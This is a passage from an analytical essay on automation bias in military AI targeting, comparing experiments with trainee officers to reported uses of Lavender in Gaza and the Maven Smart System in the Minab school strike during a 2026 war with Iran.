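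For the same reason, the experiments cannot show that the extra information improved decisions. In some civilian experiments, explanations led people to accept more of both correct and incorrect advice. Participants here may likewise have approved more strikes, whether justified or not, although the paper's abstract describes explanations as promoting more thoughtful evaluation of the system's advice. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require including proposals that the researchers knew to be wrong.

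Shereshevsky also reports that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. According to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they tested whether personnel defer more to AI than to human analysts, and found that they do not. However, this comparison would not detect an officer who approved nearly everything from both sources without checking.

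### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used scenarios with right answers in an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and was to click to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software puts on objects, and in some of those clips the labels were wrong.

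Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore every label. This warning is the opposite of the West Point claim about testing, but it carries a similar risk because it doesn't help people tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

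The trainees could not always rely on their own eyes. In the sharper version of the first set of clips, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera, according to the study's statistical model. This means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the trainees may have made more of them in this experiment by ignoring the software.

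The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. Its most precise estimates are compatible with correct labels raising the odds of a right decision by about half or lowering them by about a third, compared with the average clip.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report that participants trusted an AI too much in two experiments on simulated decisions to use lethal force. The contrast with the Australian trainees, who were less easily swayed, may reflect military training, the difficulty of the task or the warning about the labels. A survey experiment by Lushenko, of the US Army War College, found that military personnel's trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its technical features, how it would be used and who oversaw it. The survey measured stated trust, not reliance.

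### Lavender and the 20-second reviews

Lavender is a machine-learning tool that gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. According to an investigation in the NZ Herald, the Israeli military used it in Gaza to generate large numbers of potential human targets quickly. Another tool proposed buildings and other sites as targets. There is no serious dispute that these tools exist and were used to produce recommendations, but how carefully people checked those recommendations is disputed.

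The most serious allegations come from an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, which Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises. The magazine reported that Lavender had selected more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, that personnel disregarded a known error rate of 10%, and that the military deliberately attacked alleged militants in their homes with unguided bombs. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by another reader of Schneier's blog, gives a figure of more than 37,000 targets and cites reports that many operators approved them in as little as 20 seconds.

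If the figures of 37,000 names and a 10% error rate are both right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed the list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, 20 officers would have needed about 39 eight-hour days. That is a lot of work in wartime, but a large army could do it, so if the reviews really took only 20 seconds, lack of time does not fully explain why. Even ten minutes might achieve little, though, if the officer could see only the intelligence from which Lavender had calculated the score.

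The Israeli military says that only a commander can decide to use force, and that AI tools do not change this. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by *The Washington Post*, consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds probably incorrect. They interpret the military's use of Lavender as reflecting how much certainty its commanders required under the rules of engagement.

The two accounts place responsibility for errors at different levels. An operator who approves a name after 20 seconds because the software produced it shows automation bias. If commanders have decided that a fairly low score is enough, an operator can follow the rules exactly and still approve many wrong names. Commanders would then have accepted the error rate as policy, and better calibration among operators would do little to lower it. Both accounts could also be true, but of different units or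 weeks. Records of how long reviews lasted and how many names operators rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military has not published them.

According to the NZ Herald's investigation, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from AI, and several officers had long worried that the technology's speed concealed its flaws. Participants in the Israeli experiments knew the source and were more cautious about the AI, but a commander who doesn't know that a recommendation came from software cannot apply the same caution.

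### Maven in the war with Iran

The US equivalent is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Democracy Now! reports that Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the software company Palantir took over.

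Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in a US Army corps matched the performance of the targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Needing fewer staff is useful to an army, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong with a target.

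The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

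### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of those killed were pupils. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and a UN mission later counted 157.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own website, but US intelligence databases still listed the site as military.

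At least one intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting about the Pentagon's internal investigation. The analyst entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike did not see them.

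Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the error was human. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared recent satellite images with older ones, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. According to a summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

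If that is correct, the staff made an omission error: they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir has said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. After the strike, it built tools to recheck intelligence for signs that a target should be ruled out. A team that expects software to perform a check needs to know whether the software was designed to do so, just as the Asiana pilots needed to know when the autothrottle would protect their speed.

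Another account is *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's summary of CNN reporting. It says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. The two accounts could both be true, since commanders could have dismissed general warnings about old data while their staff relied on Maven to find specific problems. But the second describes people disregarding a computer's warning, which is the opposite of automation bias.

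The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the US government had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that a separate review of the intelligence had also been delayed. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers were holding back the investigation until after the 3 November elections. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), citing *The Atlantic*, reported that officials had still not given a cause.

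The latest official finding therefore comes from outside the US government. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding and does not establish what the software did.

Maven's role in the strike has not been established. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but no published official finding has confirmed this. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have approved a target that Maven proposed, relying on a record that Maven presented as current. Nothing in the public reporting suggests that the software chose to attack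 the school on its own.

### Why the experiments and the wartime reports differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the evidence is collected. Experimenters count every decision, while journalists investigate strikes that killed civilians and interview officers troubled by what they saw. Journalists have nothing to report when an officer quietly rejects a bad recommendation. The wartime accounts may show that officers sometimes relied on software without enough checking, but not how often. The NTSB's accident studies had the same weakness.

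The experiments also made wrong advice unusually easy to reject. The West Point cadets could compare the easier aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see what the stranger was holding. By contrast, an officer reviewing a name from Lavender cannot see whether the man is a militant. At Minab, a reviewer would have had to find the analyst's note in another system or ask for a comparison of satellite images. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had difficulty checking the advice they received.

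Speed, the explanation that critics of military AI mention most often, is only partly convincing. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) lists it among the pressures that can distort human oversight. But a short look can be enough to judge the advice if the answer is visible. The cadets had only seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, and still seldom followed wrong advice.

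The volume of targets probably matters more than the seconds spent on each. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check of each took an hour, checking the first day's targets would have taken 1,000 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and earlier cuts had reduced the staff working to protect civilians. By contrast, the participants at West Point and in Australia judged only 10 or 12 cases each.

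Orders from commanders could turn this workload into pressure to approve targets. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that commanders demand more targets as a war goes on, because after about two weeks they are using up their initial list. This is one person's description of a general pattern, and it does not show that officers had quotas in Gaza or Iran. Participants in the experiments, however, had no superior waiting for the next target. If commanders also decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, officers have less room for the caution that Israeli participants showed when the expected harm was high.

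Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany warn that the number of targets AI generates could be dangerous even when every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 targets a year, while an AI system identifies 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year, so this practical limit would disappear. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is an open question whether armies without such software would destroy less.

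Participants in the three military experiments also decided alone, whereas in a headquarters one person maintains the database, another proposes the target, a third reviews it and a commander approves it. Each may assume that somebody else has done the checking, as the members of Skitka's pairs may have. Information also gets lost between them. The analyst's note about Minab did not reach the planners, and Israeli leaders could not tell which reports came from software. Rank adds to the problem, because a junior reviewer who doubts a target has to hold up an operation that his superiors want to start.

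Like the experiments, the legal debate focuses narrowly on individual operators. The laws of war require attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is military, and *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* points out that discussion of this duty has concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. At Minab, a careful operator with access to only the main database probably could not have found the error, but merging the two databases years earlier might have prevented it.

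Participants may also have behaved differently because researchers were watching, as a reader of Schneier's blog suggested. Soldiers who know that an experiment is about AI may want to look independent of it. This could have contributed to the Israeli results, but it does not explain the Australian ones well, because trainees trying to look careful would presumably not have shot so many people holding cameras. Officers in a real headquarters are also observed in a sense, since they know that an inquiry may later examine their decisions.

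Of these explanations, the difficulty of checking and the division of work have the most support, because they also account for errors on *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries, which had no modern AI. Pressure to approve is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few anonymous or general accounts. For Lavender, the threshold that commanders chose may matter more than any of these explanations.

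Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams. Such a study could have one officer prepare targets and another approve them, and tell only half of the approving officers which targets came from software. Some target files would contain an outdated record that a second database contradicted. The researchers could measure how often each team caught the error, and whether setting a minimum number of approvals made teams miss more errors. Armed forces could run the same test in their own exercises, with their own software and ranks. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.
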